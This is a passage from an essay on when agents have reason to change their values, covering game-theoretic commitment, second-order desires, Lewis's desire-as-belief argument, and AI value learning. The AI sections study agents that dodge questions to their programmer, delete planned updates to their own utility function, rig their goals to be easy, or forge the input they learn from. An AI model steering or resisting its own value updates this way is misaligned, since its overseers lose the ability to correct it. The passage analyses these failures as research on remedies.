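| Keep 1/2 and 1/2 | −1/2 | −1/2 | −1 |
| Change to 1/3 and 2/3 | −5/9 | 0 | −5/9 |

The −5/9 is an average over the two worlds. If the first world is actual, each of her new credences is off by 2/3, and her score is −8/9. If the second is actual, each is off by 1/3, and her score is −2/9. The change therefore lowers her score by 1/18 on average today and raises it by 1/2 tomorrow.

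The change can benefit her even if she is unsure that God will keep the promise. Suppose God tells her the truth with probability q and otherwise leaves her with the new prior for the second day. Her expected total is then −5/9 × (2 − q), so the change is worth making if q is above 1/5.

None of this conflicts with strict propriety. By her present prior, 1/2 and 1/2 are still the most accurate credences for today. Strict propriety compares probability functions as mathematical objects, regardless of who holds them or what happens as a result. Ye's total also includes the consequences of holding a function, and these differ from person to person.

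The offer looks like a bribe, since it gives her no evidence that the second world is more likely. If God had offered money, nobody would think that the payment made her new credences more reasonable. Ye can answer that God is offering her accuracy, which was supposed to give her a reason to keep her prior. But the same reasoning would justify some strange trades. Suppose someone could learn the answers to ten yes-or-no questions that she now considers toss-ups by becoming certain that Paris is in Spain. Her squared error would rise by about 1 on Paris and fall by a total of 2.5 on the other questions. She might have good reason to want this trade, but she would still have no reason to think that Paris is in Spain.

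Evidentialists would reject God's offer because they hold that beliefs should always fit one's present evidence. Ye replies that the argument is meant only for people who judge a change of prior by its expected accuracy, the standard used in the usual argument against changing priors. Ye adds that the argument is compatible with a weaker, "dynamic" evidentialism, on which departures from the evidence should become rarer as an inquiry goes on. Someone who has learned most of what there is to know has little to gain from further experiments with her prior. This limits how often she would depart from her evidence, but an evidentialist will say that each departure is still a mistake.

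There are independent reasons to doubt that beliefs must always fit present evidence. In *Dynamic Rationality and Disproportionate Belief*, Schwarz (2025) imagines a woman who sets up a machine to make a perfect copy of her kitchen with her sitting in it. On Monday she is sure that she is the original. Once the copy exists, she and it have the same experiences and apparent memories, so on a common view of evidence, her evidence no longer favours her being the original over her being the copy. If she therefore lowers her credence that she is the original to 0.5, her beliefs become less accurate, as she could have foreseen. She could also lose money. On Monday she would pay $0.90 for a ticket worth $1 if she once went to school, which the copy never did. On Saturday, after the copy is made, she would sell the ticket back for $0.60. Schwarz concludes that she should stay confident that she is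 the original.

This only partly helps Ye. Schwarz's example supports keeping a belief that one's evidence no longer supports, but God's offer requires adopting a belief that the evidence never supported. Schwarz's main principle is that people shouldn't revise a belief in response to information they considered irrelevant to it, and God's offer is irrelevant to which world is actual. But Schwarz allows that there may be exceptions, including chances to improve one's beliefs without relevant evidence.

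Outside such stories, Ye suggests two ways that changing a prior can bring information. People are generally better at finding flaws in reasoning that goes against their beliefs, so someone who gave up her old prior might see more clearly what was wrong with it. Confidence can also motivate research. A scientist who is neutral about a theory may not bother to test it but would run the experiments if she believed it. Pretending to believe it might not be enough. Ye does not expect these benefits for someone who will soon die, already has most of the relevant information, or will receive the same information whatever she believes.

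There is a further limit, because the scientist will interpret her results with her new prior. Suppose that her credence in the theory is 0.5, and that the available test gives the right answer 80 per cent of the time. By her present prior, she expects these squared errors:

| | Before the test | After the test | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep 0.5 and run no test | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| Move to 0.7 and run the test | 0.29 | 0.18 | 0.47 |
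| Move to 0.9 and run the test | 0.41 | 0.30 | 0.71 |
| Keep 0.5 and run the test | 0.25 | 0.16 | 0.41 |

Moving to 0.7 helps a little if she would not otherwise run the test. Moving to 0.9 leaves her worse off than if she had learned nothing, because she would still be 69 per cent confident in the theory after a negative result. In Ye's own example, God reveals the truth outright, so the new prior can't distort what she learns.

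The last row of the table gives the best total, but only someone who can test a theory she doesn't believe can achieve it. This supports a reviewer's objection, reported by Ye, that changing priors may help only imperfect reasoners, who would do better to become ideal. Ye replies that they can't become ideal, and that it is worth asking what their second-best option is. The reviewer also doubted that such people can control their priors, and Ye answers that they can change their standards gradually, even if not at will. The first objection doesn't apply to God's offer, however, because even a perfect reasoner could get that information only by changing her prior.

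### Values that change what other people do

Two drivers are heading towards each other on a narrow road. Each can swerve or drive on. In this game, known as chicken, the first number in each cell is her utility and the second is his:

| | He swerves | He drives on |
|---|---|---|
| She swerves | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| She drives on | 4, 1 | 0, 0 |

If neither knows what the other will do, there is an equilibrium in which each swerves with probability 1/2. Swerving is then worth 0.5 × 3 + 0.5 × 1 = 2 to her, and driving on is worth 0.5 × 4 = 2, so she has no reason to favour either. Each has an expected payoff of 2, and they crash a quarter of the time.

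Suppose she comes to hate yielding, and now values any outcome in which she swerves 4 less than before. Swerving is then worth −1 to her if he swerves and −3 if he drives on, while driving on is still worth 4 if he swerves and 0 if he drives on. She will therefore drive on whatever he does. If he can see this, he will swerve, because he prefers 1 to 0. She then gets an outcome worth 4 by her original utility function as well as her new one, so the original function gives her a reason to replace it.

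She could not get the same result by keeping her original values and announcing that she will drive on. He knows that if he ignored the announcement, she would rather swerve and get 1 than crash and get 0.

In *The Strategy of Conflict*, the economist Thomas Schelling (1980) studies ways around this problem. He suggests, half seriously, that the first driver to be fully and visibly insured wins the right of way, since that driver no longer has a reason to avoid an accident. A negotiator can also bring in someone with different incentives. A private motorist may be unable to threaten convincingly to sue over a small claim, but an insurance company can, because it has a reputation to protect in later cases. Schelling writes that, for the same reason, it may be rational to choose irrational partners or agents.

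In one of Schelling's examples, an employer moves second, after seeing what a rival has done. The table gives the employer's payoff, then the rival's, and then what an agent would get if the employer handed over the move:

| | Rival plays I | Rival plays II |
|---|---|---|
| Reply with A | 5, 3, 2 | 0, 2, 1 |
| Reply with B | 0, 4, 1 | 1, 5, 0 |

An employer who replies in person will answer I with A and II with B. The rival foresees this and plays II, which leaves the employer with 1. The agent does better with A whether the rival plays I or II. If the agent replies instead, the rival gets 3 from I and 2 from II, so the rival plays I and the employer gets 5. After paying the agent 2, the employer keeps 3, which is still more than 1.

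Company owners can do something similar when they decide how to pay their managers. Fershtman and Judd (1987), in *Equilibrium Incentives in Oligopoly*, model owners who care only about profit, but who can reward managers partly for sales revenue. For example, suppose two firms make the same product at a cost of 10 per unit, and the price is 40 minus their total output. Each manager knows how the other is paid and chooses how much to produce. With two owners choosing at once, the model's equilibrium puts a weight of 40 per cent on profit and 60 per cent on revenue. The owners' profits are then as follows, with the first owner's given first:

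| | Second manager maximises profit | Second manager has the mixed incentive |
|---|---|---|
| First manager maximises profit | 100, 100 | 64, 112 |
| First manager has the mixed incentive | 112, 64 | 72, 72 |

A manager with the mixed incentive produces more, and a profit-seeking rival who knows this produces less to avoid driving the price down further. An owner therefore makes more profit by hiring someone who doesn't aim to maximise it. But if both owners do this, each makes 72 instead of 100.

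The result depends on how the firms compete. Fershtman and Judd find that if the firms sell somewhat different products and choose prices instead of quantities, owners should penalise sales. Their managers then charge more, which encourages the rival to charge more too, and both owners gain. A firm with no competitors gains nothing from either distortion, and the incentive to distort disappears when there are very many competitors.

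All of these devices work only if the other side knows about them. A driver who secretly comes to hate yielding gains nothing by it, and will crash if neither driver yields. The value must also be hard to fake, or every driver would claim to have it and nobody would have reason to believe them. Frank (1987), in *If Homo Economicus Could Choose His Own Utility Function*, gives the example of blushing. A blush can expose a lie and embarrass the liar, but a person known to blush can gain a great deal when others need to trust her. If anyone could suppress a blush, its absence would not show that a person was telling the truth.

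The effect of a binding commitment also depends on timing. Schelling imagines a culture in which everyone treats the words "cross my heart" as absolutely binding. If two people there bargain face to face, the first to make an offer with those words wins. But if they bargain by letter, both may sign binding offers before either receives the other's, and then they can't reach a deal.

The drivers face the same danger if each must decide whether to acquire the stubborn value before seeing what the other has done. If both keep their original values, each expects 2 as before. If only one changes, that driver gets 4 and the other gets 1. If both change, they crash and get 0. In the symmetric equilibrium of this larger game, each changes with probability 2/3 and expects 4/3, which is less than the 2 each would expect if neither could change.

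### Whether the agent must really change what it wants

The other driver swerves because he expects her to drive on, and her reason for doing so doesn't matter to him. If she could make herself drive on with her original values, and he could see that, she wouldn't need new ones. An updateless agent might manage this, since it sticks to the policy that was best from the start. The other driver would then be responding to her policy, as the argument for keeping one's utility function assumes. But if she always chooses what is best by her values at the time, she can't carry out that policy without changing those values, so she has a reason to change them.

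The philosopher David Gauthier thought that if adopting a disposition serves a person's preferences, it is rational for her to act on that disposition later, even when the act itself no longer serves them. MacIntosh (1992), in *Preference-Revision and the Paradoxes of Instrumental Rationality*, rejects this because he thinks a rational choice must always serve the preferences a person has when she makes it. He concludes that she should change her preferences first and then act on the new ones.

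MacIntosh's main example is a leader who wants as few people as possible to be harmed. An enemy will attack unless it expects retaliation, but retaliating after an attack would only cause more harm. MacIntosh thinks the leader should come to prefer retaliation for its own sake. A leader who wanted to retaliate only as a deterrent would have no reason to do it once deterrence had failed, and the enemy would know this. On his figures, the new preference has a 99 per cent chance of preventing 100 harms and a 1 per cent chance of leading to 100, so it prevents a net 98 harms in expectation. The alternative is to avoid the 50 harms that retaliation would cause.

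He adds that the leader should come to want retaliation only against attackers whom a threat could have deterred, because wanting to punish the others would do no good, even before an attack.

The gains from such a change come before the attack. If the attack happens anyway, the leader will act on the new preference, and the outcome will be worse than doing nothing, judged by the original preference. The leader will not regret this, because the original preference is gone, but must accept the risk of it when deciding to change, as with an ordinary gamble.

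MacIntosh argues that it can be rational to change a preference for its effects, even though it would be irrational to believe something for money. Beliefs have to follow the evidence, on this view, but no comparable standard forbids changing a basic preference to serve the preferences one has. Someone who thinks some things are objectively worth wanting will disagree. MacIntosh replies that even if some things are, it might be objectively right to acquire a preference for a bad act if having the preference prevents enough harm.

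He also holds that a rational agent will acquire the new preference directly when it sees that the preference would help, much as people acquire beliefs when they see evidence. This is hard to believe of human beings, since few could come to love revenge by calculating its benefits. But his argument doesn't depend on this, because he also allows that it can be rational to arrange experiences that would gradually instil the preference.

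### The smoker who would rather not want to smoke

The drivers and the leader want new values because of how other people will respond. But a smoker may want to lose her craving for cigarettes even if nobody else will ever know. In 1971, Harry Frankfurt called wishes like hers second-order desires, and thought the capacity for them was central to being a person. Jeffrey's *Preference among Preferences* (1974) brought the idea into decision theory.

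In Jeffrey's theory, an agent can assign a utility to anything that might be true, including statements about what she herself prefers. The smoker can therefore rank situations that differ in her desires as well as in what she does. Suppose that she assigns these utilities:

| | She smokes | She doesn't smoke |
|---|---|---|
| She wants cigarettes | 4 | 2 |
| She doesn't want cigarettes | 3 | 10 |

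Tonight she feels the craving, and abstaining would not make her think it had gone, so she chooses between the two entries in the top row and smokes. If she could take a medicine that removed the craving, she would choose between the entries in the bottom row and not smoke, so the medicine is worth 10 to her. She can consistently prefer smoking to not smoking and also prefer not to have that preference, because the first preference compares two acts given her craving, while the second compares having the craving with being free of it.

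For the medicine to be worth taking, her craving must make a difference apart from what it leads her to do. If smoking were worth 4 and abstaining 2 whether or not she wanted cigarettes, the medicine would only lower her payoff from 4 to 2, and she should refuse it for the same reason that Gandhi refuses the pill. In the table, she prefers the bottom row because an unsatisfied craving is unpleasant and because she would enjoy not smoking if she didn't want to smoke. She might also dislike being a person who craves cigarettes, regardless of how the craving feels.

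Whether the smoker would accept a lock on her cigarettes shows whether she wants different desires or only different behaviour. With the cigarettes locked away, she would stop smoking but still crave them, an outcome she values at 2, so she should refuse the lock and take the medicine. Another smoker might assign 7 to abstaining despite a craving and 4 to smoking. By her own utilities, she should abstain tonight, and expected utility theory treats it as a mistake if she smokes anyway. She might be glad of the lock, because much of what she wants is a change in how she acts.

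Frankfurt described the opposite case, in which someone wants to have a desire but not to act on it. A psychotherapist who treats addicts might want to feel a craving for a drug, to understand his patients better, and still not want the craving to lead him to take the drug.

Some models of second-order preference concern only behaviour. In *A Representation of Preference over Preferences and the Act of Choosing*, Ji (2025) uses "preferring a preference" to mean preferring to behave as if one had it. In Ji's example, Amy finds the dishes unwashed. She may be upset that they are dirty, that her husband chose not to wash them, or that he dislikes washing them even when he does it willingly. Ji's model covers the second complaint but not the third.

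It gives the value of choosing an option x from a menu A as

V(x, A) = v(x) − v(r(A))

where v ranks the options as the agent thinks she ideally should, and r(A) is an option on the menu that she uses for comparison. Suppose an alcoholic thinks that he should prefer coffee to beer, and gives coffee a v of 10 and beer a v of 4. If he compares his choice with the worst option on the menu, choosing coffee over beer is worth 6, which might represent pride. If he compares it with the best option, choosing coffee is worth 0 and choosing beer is worth −6, which might represent guilt. In that case he may prefer a menu with only beer on it, since drinking the only thing available has a value of 0. This concerns only how he values the act of choosing, and Ji treats his preferences about what he drinks separately.

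*Second-Order Preferences and Instrumental Rationality* (2011) argues that preferences about one's preferences bear on an act only so far as the act would change or maintain the preferences they are about. On this view, the smoker's second-order preference need not decide whether she smokes tonight, even if it is the more considered of the two. It gives her a reason to take the medicine, but not to refuse a cigarette that would leave her craving as it is. In practice, many cigarettes help keep a craving going, so her second-order preference will often count against smoking as well.

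The smoker wants different desires in the everyday sense, but she doesn't need a new utility function to get them. The function in the table already ranks all four situations, with her craving counted as a fact about the world. Taking the medicine changes the craving, which is an improvement according to her present utility function, and that function can stay the same afterward.

A utility function can also rank other utility functions, and it can rank one of them above itself. Consider a man who cares little about strangers but would like to be someone who cares about them. He expects that if he did care, he would give away comforts that he now values at 30. If he assigns a value of 40 to being a caring person, he should make the change, which leaves him better off by 10 on his present scale. Changing only his behaviour would not help, because he would lose the same 30 without becoming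 a caring person.

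## Value change as learning

The man who would like to care about strangers knows what he values, including how much he would value being different. Many people, though, suspect that something they want is not worth wanting, or can't decide between two ideas of a good life. The argument that a rational agent prefers its own utility function assumes that the agent knows this function and regards it as settled. An agent that is unsure which function is right has a reason to find out, and the answer may change what it pursues.

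*Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a child who is unsure whether to become a banker or a doctor and can ask a parent. The paper models this as a small grid game, with money one step north of the agent, a stethoscope one step south and the agent's father one step west. If banking is the right career, the agent gets a reward of 10 for reaching the money and 0 for reaching the stethoscope. If medicine is right, it gets 1 for the stethoscope and 0 for the money. Each step reduces the reward by 0.1 in either case. The agent thinks the two careers are equally likely to be right, and will accept whatever its father says.

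| | Banking is right | Medicine is right | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Take the money now | 9.9 | −0.1 | 4.9 |
| Take the stethoscope now | −0.1 | 0.9 | 0.4 |
| Ask the father, then act | 9.7 | 0.7 | 5.2 |

Asking takes two extra steps, a penalty of 0.2, but it gets the agent the stethoscope in the half of cases where medicine is right, which is worth 0.5 on average. The agent should therefore ask, for the same reason that Good's theorem gives for looking at the sky before packing an umbrella.

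If the father says "medicine", the agent will turn down money that it would have taken a moment earlier. Its working values have changed, since it used to value the money at 5 and now values it at nothing. But it still weights each candidate utility function by its probability of being right. In effect, the agent has a single utility function that covers both what happens and which career is right, and the father's answer is evidence about the right career. The agent can therefore welcome a change in its working values without giving up this underlying utility function.

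The deeper standard has to include an exchange rate between the candidates, and the father's answer doesn't supply one. If we divide every number in the medicine function by ten, someone certain that medicine is right will still make the same choices. But for the undecided agent, taking the money immediately is then worth 4.945 and asking first is worth 4.885, so it no longer asks. An agent that is unsure what to value must therefore already have settled how much is at stake if each candidate is right.

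### Steering what one learns

An agent that learns its values from other people may be able to choose what it learns, whereas a person can't change the weather by choosing which forecast to read. *Motivated Value Selection for Artificial Agents* (Armstrong, 2015) illustrates this with an agent that is evenly split between valuing cakes and valuing deaths. It can bake one cake or cause three deaths, and it can first ask its programmer which is right.

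If the agent doesn't ask, it will cause three deaths, which it values at 0.5 × 3 = 1.5. If it asks, and thinks both answers equally likely, it expects 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 3 = 2, so it asks. But if it has worked out that the programmer will say "cake", asking is worth only 1. Not asking is still worth 1.5, because its values stay evenly split until it hears the answer. It therefore avoids the question and causes three deaths. If it could instead make three cakes or cause one death, it would give up as much as 1.5 to hear "cake".

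The calculation scores the agent's later acts by the values it will have when it performs them. An agent that scored them by its present, evenly split values would refuse to ask even if it couldn't predict the answer, because asking would be worth 1 and not asking would be worth 1.5. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) points out that, for the same reason, an agent might remove planned updates to its utility function from its own design.

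Scoring later acts by later values avoids this, but it would also lead an agent to seek out whichever values are easiest to satisfy, like the hedonistic chess player that rewrites its own goal. Armstrong therefore adds a second condition. For every candidate function u and every act a,

E[P(u is right) after doing a] = P(u is right) now

Armstrong calls this "conservation of expected ethics". Asking may move the agent's credence that cake is right from 0.5 to 0 or 1, but, as with the reflection principle, its expected credence after asking must still be 0.5. An agent that can foresee the answer "cake" must therefore already be certain that cake is right. It will bake one whether or not it asks, so it gains nothing by avoiding the question.

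The condition is still too weak, because the programmer's answer can be correlated with which option is easier. Suppose the agent will be able to produce three of one thing or one of the other, but doesn't yet know which is easier. If it doesn't ask the programmer which is right, it will produce three of the easier thing, for an expected value of 1.5. If it expects the programmer to say that the harder thing is right, asking has an expected value of only 1, so it will avoid asking. Yet its average credence in cake is 0.5 whether it asks or not, so the condition is met. Armstrong therefore requires the equation to hold given any further fact, such as that deaths are the easier option. The agent must then already believe that if deaths turn out to be easier, cake is right, so it gains nothing by not asking.

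Armstrong and colleagues give a chess example that shows the same weakness. A coin toss decides whether an agent plays white or black, and the agent will then value a win for its own side. Before the toss, the agent can flip a switch that makes it value a win for its opponent instead. Either way, it has an even chance of ending up wanting white to win, so the simple condition holds. But losing at chess is much easier than winning, so the agent flips the switch. The stronger condition forbids this because, if the coin lands heads, the switch determines what the agent will value.

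The more general remedy in the 2020 paper is to make the right function depend on a fact that the agent can discover but not affect. Without this, an agent in the grid game that changes its values only when it hears an answer will never ask if it knows that both parents are certain to say "medicine". It will take the money and value this at 4.9, although the medicine function values it at −0.1. If the parents' answers are independent, the agent will ask its father because he is nearer. But if its mother is the one who knows which function is right, his answer will often be wrong, and the agent will get 2.45 on average instead of the 5.0 it would get by asking her.

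One way to supply a fact the agent can't change is to refer to what would have happened without the agent. An agent told to value whatever someone writes in an envelope an hour from now can forge the message. If it is instead told to value what that person would have written had nobody switched the agent on, it learns nothing by forging a message.

With values of this kind, an agent's opinion about what is right works like its other opinions, and it has no reason to avoid free information about it. But Armstrong doesn't know how to build such an agent in general, and suspects that the stronger condition may be too strong to be useful. Armstrong and colleagues add that if people can adjust a learning process while it is running, the agent will almost certainly be able to steer it. People also seem able to steer how they learn values, since they can choose their friends and books partly for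 the values they expect to pick up from them.

### Paying an agent to accept new values

Armstrong's other method doesn't require the agent to have probabilities over candidate functions. It lets the agent swap one function for another, and adjusts its total score so that it neither gains nor loses by the swap. When the agent changes from u to v, its new utility function is

v − E(v, if it changes) + E(u, if it doesn't change)

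Suppose the agent expects to score 10 by u if nothing changes, and 4 by v if it switches. The formula adds 6 to its score if it switches. The agent then expects 10 either way, so it has no reason to cause the change or to prevent it. If v were so easy to satisfy that the agent expected to score 25, the formula would subtract 15, again leaving it with 10. Because the adjustment is a constant, it doesn't affect the agent's later choices, and the agent pursues v exactly as if v had always been its utility function.

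In *Proper value learning through indifference*, Armstrong introduces the idea with a donor who gives £10 a day to a malaria charity and thinks a pound given to Oxfam does a tenth as much good. Someone who wants her to switch to Oxfam need only give the malaria charity £9 a day in her place, because by her standards her £10 to Oxfam will still do as much good as £1 to the malaria charity. Similarly, the least compensation Gandhi should accept for becoming a murderer is the difference, by his present values, between what he would do as he is and what he would do afterwards.

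Armstrong first tried to set the agent's payment using only the old function, u, but that fails even in a trivial case. Suppose the agent expects to score 10 under u, and the new function, v, is the same except that every outcome scores 10 less. The agent will behave identically after the change, so it loses nothing as measured by u and gets no payment. But its score will fall from 10 to 0, so it will resist the change. The corrected formula pays the agent the score it expected under u, which is 10, minus the score it expects under v, which is 0.

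Indifference has odd results. Suppose a gardener designed this way can plant ten trees today or twelve tomorrow, and knows she will lose all interest in trees overnight. She will wait, and then plant none, because her reward depends on what she would have achieved if she had kept her old values, which is twelve trees if she waits and ten if she doesn't. Until the change, she acts as if it were never going to happen. For a slight gain by today's values, she would therefore destroy something she knows she will treasure next week. Armstrong also reports the concern that such an agent might not maintain the mechanism that updates its values, or might build helpers that lack it.

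A commenter on Armstrong's post objected that this isn't learning, since the agent just passively accepts values from someone else. Armstrong replied that the agent accepts only changes that come by an approved route and resists the rest. That answers a worry about sabotage, but the commenter's description seems fair. The undecided child will walk two extra steps to hear her father's answer because she expects to learn from it. The indifferent agent has no such reason to make an effort, since it doesn't regard the new utility function as any more likely to be right than the old one.

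### What there is to learn

The child's question makes sense only if something determines which career is right. Armstrong takes no position on whether anything does, and uses "moral fact" to mean any fact that an agent's programmers have made relevant to its values. Philosophers disagree about whether there are comparable facts for people to discover.

Moral realists hold that some things are good or bad regardless of what anyone thinks. If they are right, a person can learn about value much as she learns about rainfall, and she can't change the truth by choosing whom to ask. But the existence of such facts wouldn't by itself give everyone a reason to look for them. Someone whose utility function gives no weight to what is really good could learn all about it, carry on as before, and lose nothing by her own standard.

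Idealised subjectivism holds that what is good for someone to pursue is whatever she would want if she were better informed and had thought things through. She can then be mistaken about her values even if nothing has value independently of her. Some of her mistakes are only about means and need no special theory, such as giving money to a charity because she wrongly thinks it digs wells. The view is more distinctive when someone has all the relevant facts and still feels torn.

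Suppose a woman can't decide whether to stay on her family's farm or leave to become a musician. If she spends a year on the farm and then a year in an orchestra, she will come to think that loyalty matters most, but if she starts with the orchestra, she will come to think that using her talent does. Both routes give her the same experiences, and neither involves a lie or a mistake in logic. If she should want whatever she would want after reflection, the answer depends on which route she takes. She would then choose her values by choosing a route, just as a child who knows that one parent will recommend banking and the other medicine can choose the advice by choosing which parent to ask.

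She might look for a route that is better than the others no matter who takes it. Complete information is the obvious candidate, but she could know every fact about farms and orchestras and still not know how to weigh loyalty against talent. A mind that could hold every relevant fact would also be very unlike hers, so she might reasonably wonder why its wishes should count as her own.

She could instead use the method of reflection she now trusts most. But she may be as torn about methods as about careers, and her trust in a method could be mistaken. To work out which method she would trust after reflecting properly, she would first need to know what proper reflection is. Using a method to justify itself doesn't help, since indoctrination may also leave the pupil grateful for it. Lewis's crystal gazer had the same kind of support for her method.

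Reflection can still be useful despite these difficulties. If every method she finds at all credible would lead her to stop competing with her brother, she has learned something about what to want, even if the methods disagree about the orchestra. But where they disagree, there may be no fact for her to discover, and she will have to decide.

On a third view, only a person's present preferences determine what she should value. She can still learn what will satisfy those preferences, and she may learn what they are, since people are often wrong about how much they want something. But if she comes to want something new for its own sake, she has replaced a value rather than corrected a mistake. On this view, probabilities over utility functions make sense only as probabilities about what she already prefers. The case for welcoming value change as discovery is therefore strongest if realism is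 true, and it extends to idealised subjectivism only to the extent that different ways of reflecting lead to the same values.

### Desire as belief about the good

If people can discover what is good, one might expect a rational person's desires to follow her beliefs about it. In *Desire as Belief* (1988), David Lewis defended the contrary view, associated with David Hume, that we are "moved entirely by desire". Lewis tested a precise version of the opposing idea, that a rational person desires something exactly as much as she believes it would be good. Write V(A) for how much she desires A, on a scale from 0 to 1, and G for the proposition that A would be good. The thesis is then

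V(A) = P(G)

Lewis argued that no one who learns by conditioning can keep to this, except in trivial cases. The simplest version of the proof also assumes that finding out that A is true doesn't change how desirable A is. Suppose a woman gives a probability of 1/2 to the council building a bridge and 1/2 to the bridge being a good thing, and treats these as independent. A reliable friend then tells her that either the council will build the bridge or it would be a good thing. Conditioning on this changes her credences as follows:

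| | Before: good | Before: not good | After: good | After: not good |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Council builds it | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| Council doesn't build it | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/3 | 0 |

Her credence that the bridge would be good is now 2/3, so she should desire it to degree 2/3. If she then learns that the council will build it, her credence that it is good falls to 1/2, and so should her desire. But Lewis assumed that learning this would leave her desire unchanged.

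*Desire, Expectation and Invariance* (2015) rejects that assumption. In Jeffrey's decision theory, which Lewis was using, the desirability of a proposition measures how welcome the news of its truth would be, and news that someone already expects is worth little to her. If a world with the bridge is better by 10 than one without it, hearing that the council will build it is worth 5 to someone who gave it an even chance, 1 to someone who was 90 per cent sure, and nothing to someone who was certain, even though all three agree about how good the bridge is. Lewis thought that the assumption had to hold for completely detailed possibilities, since each of these would already include a hypothesis about what is good. The paper replies that such possibilities would have to include claims about their own goodness, and that someone who links desire to belief doesn't have to accept that such possibilities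 exist.

The same paper shows that Lewis's target is mistaken for a simpler reason. Two friends, Ann and Bob, fall overboard. Someone watching is almost certain that saving Ann would be good, and also that saving both would be good. Her two credences are close to the maximum of 1, but she wants both friends saved about twice as much as she wants Ann saved. A credence measures how sure she is that something is good, not how good she thinks it is.

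Broome (1991), in *Desire, belief and expectation*, had already proposed that desire should match expected goodness instead. If saving one friend has a goodness of 10 and saving both has 20, someone certain of this should want the second twice as much. Broome held that this thesis is consistent with decision theory and that Hume's followers and opponents could both accept it. Nissan-Rozen (2015), in *A triviality result for the "desire by necessity" thesis*, proved that, given three other reasonable conditions, it holds only in trivial cases. *Desire, Expectation and Invariance* nevertheless finds the thesis consistent with decision theory, provided the content of propositions about value is not fixed.

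Lewis's proof doesn't apply to the undecided child, although she also values each option by its expected goodness. She uses the probability that a career is right given what she does, whereas the proof depends on that probability staying equal to the unconditional one after every piece of evidence. Armstrong's stronger condition does require something like this. Suppose an agent is as likely as not to ask the programmer, and considers the fact "either I will ask, or cake is right". Its credence in cake is 2/3 given that fact, but 1/2 if it also supposes that it will ask. So the condition can't hold for every fact, and must at least exclude some facts about the agent's own acts. Armstrong allowed that some restriction might be necessary.

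In *Desire Beyond Belief*, Hájek and Pettit (2004) suggest another way to keep the link between desire and belief. Lewis's proof assumes that "A would be good" expresses the same proposition before and after the agent learns something. If what counts as good depends partly on the agent's state of mind, the sentence may express a different proposition after she learns, and her desire can match her belief throughout. Lewis foresaw this move and thought it too easy, because for almost any degree of desire, the agent believes some proposition to that degree. Hájek and Pettit answer that several serious ethical theories make "good" or "right" depend on the agent in this way, so the proposition need not be arbitrary.

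Their reply preserves the link but somewhat weakens the idea of value change as learning. If the woman's new evidence changes what "good" means for her, her later belief that the bridge is good doesn't correct her earlier belief that it isn't, because the two are about different things.

Other critics doubt that Lewis's proof works. *David Hume, David Lewis, and decision theory* argues that his opponents can escape it by adopting a version of causal decision theory, or by insisting that it applies only to extremely idealised agents. Campbell (2017), in *Against Lewis on 'Desire as Belief'*, argues that one of the proof's assumptions is false by principles Lewis accepted. The result therefore gives a rational agent little reason to think it can't learn what to want. It does show that such an agent needs to represent how good things might be, as well as how likely they are to be good.

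### Values that lose their object

An agent can also discover that the world doesn't contain the things it cared about. De Blanc (2011), in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, gives the example of an agent that wants to keep a room at a certain temperature, and whose designers defined temperature by the movement of atoms. If the agent adopts quantum physics, its new model of the world may contain no clearly defined atoms. Its utility function would then refer to things missing from the model, and the agent couldn't plan until it had translated the function into the model's terms.

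De Blanc's method matches each state in the new picture with one or more states in the old picture, and gives it their utility. The match should let each picture, once translated, predict the same observations and the same effects of the agent's acts as the other. De Blanc tested this on an agent that believes it is in a corridor with four places and wants to stand at the right-hand end. The agent can see only whether it is at the left end, at the right end or somewhere between. It then discovers that the corridor has five places. The best match that the program found was:

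| Place in the new corridor | Place in the old corridor |
|---|---|
| 1 (left end) | 1 |
| 2 | 2 |
| 3 | 2 or 3, about equally |
| 4 | 3 |
| 5 (right end) | 4 |

The agent still wants to stand at the right-hand end. This looks like learning, since the agent has found out where that end is and its goal hasn't changed.

But suppose the agent had wanted to stand in the third of the four places. That place was both two steps from the left end and one step from the right, and in the longer corridor these are different places. De Blanc's method gives the full utility to the fourth place, next to the right end, and half of it to the third. The agent's old utility function didn't favour either, because both descriptions fit the same place in the old corridor. The method assigns these utilities by comparing the structure of the two corridors, which is no evidence about what the agent wanted.

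A further reason behind the old value could settle the question properly. If the agent wanted the third place because it was near a heater at the right-hand end, it should now stand in the fourth. The same is true of people. Suppose a man tends his grandmother's grave because he believes that she can see him, and then loses that belief. If all he wanted was to please her, he still has that wish but can no longer act on it, so only his beliefs have changed. If he was also tending the grave to honour her memory, he has a reason to continue. But he may never have separated the two motives, and there may be nothing in his past that shows which mattered to him. In that case, when he decides whether to go on, he is settling something that his old values left open rather than finding out what he valued.

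An agent can reduce this problem by preparing for it. De Blanc suggests giving an agent probabilities over many possible pictures of the world and translating its utility function into all of them before it starts. Adopting a new picture would then be ordinary learning, provided it was one of those already included. *Model-based Utility Functions* (2011) proposes defining an agent's utility by specifications, which it matches to objects once it has learned what the world contains. The agent then knows its utility function partly by description, much as the farmer knew the forecaster's credence only as "whatever he announces". But a specification may fit several things in the world or none, whereas the forecaster was certain to announce exactly one number.

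## Who must endorse a change of values

People's values can also change without their learning anything new. Suppose a woman doesn't want children and values her evenings with friends. She has seen several of those friends become parents, and she expects that a child would change her as it changed them, so that she would value the child's company far more than her friends'. Her present utility function favors staying childless, but the one she would acquire favors having the child. The change wouldn't correct a mistake about what she wants, and she has no rival she needs to impress with it.

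On expected utility theory, she should choose by what she values, but the theory leaves open whether that means now or later. Four tests suggest themselves:

- **Earlier self:** the change is acceptable if the person approves of it beforehand.
- **Later self:** it is acceptable if she approves of it afterwards.
- **Agreement:** it is acceptable only if she approves both before and after.
- **Process:** it is acceptable if it came about in a sound way, whatever either self thinks of the result.

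### The tests applied to four cases

Another case, besides the reluctant parent, is Derek Parfit's Russian nobleman, a young socialist who will one day inherit large estates. He means to give the land to the peasants but expects his ideals to fade, so he signs a document that will give the land away automatically and that only his wife can revoke. He makes her promise never to revoke it, even if he asks her to, which he does in middle age.

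In the third case, from *Remaining True to Ourselves* (Franklin-Hall, 2024), Ms. Bell used to care a great deal about keeping certain heirlooms in her family. She now has relatively advanced dementia and gives them away to neighbours and friends, which brings her real joy. Lastly, suppose a violinist can take a pill that would make her indifferent to music, devoted to sorting gravel, and glad for the rest of her life that she took it.

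| | Earlier self approves | Later self approves | Both approve | Process is sound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reluctant parent | No | Yes | No | Apparently |
| Nobleman | No | Yes | No | Depends on why his ideals faded |
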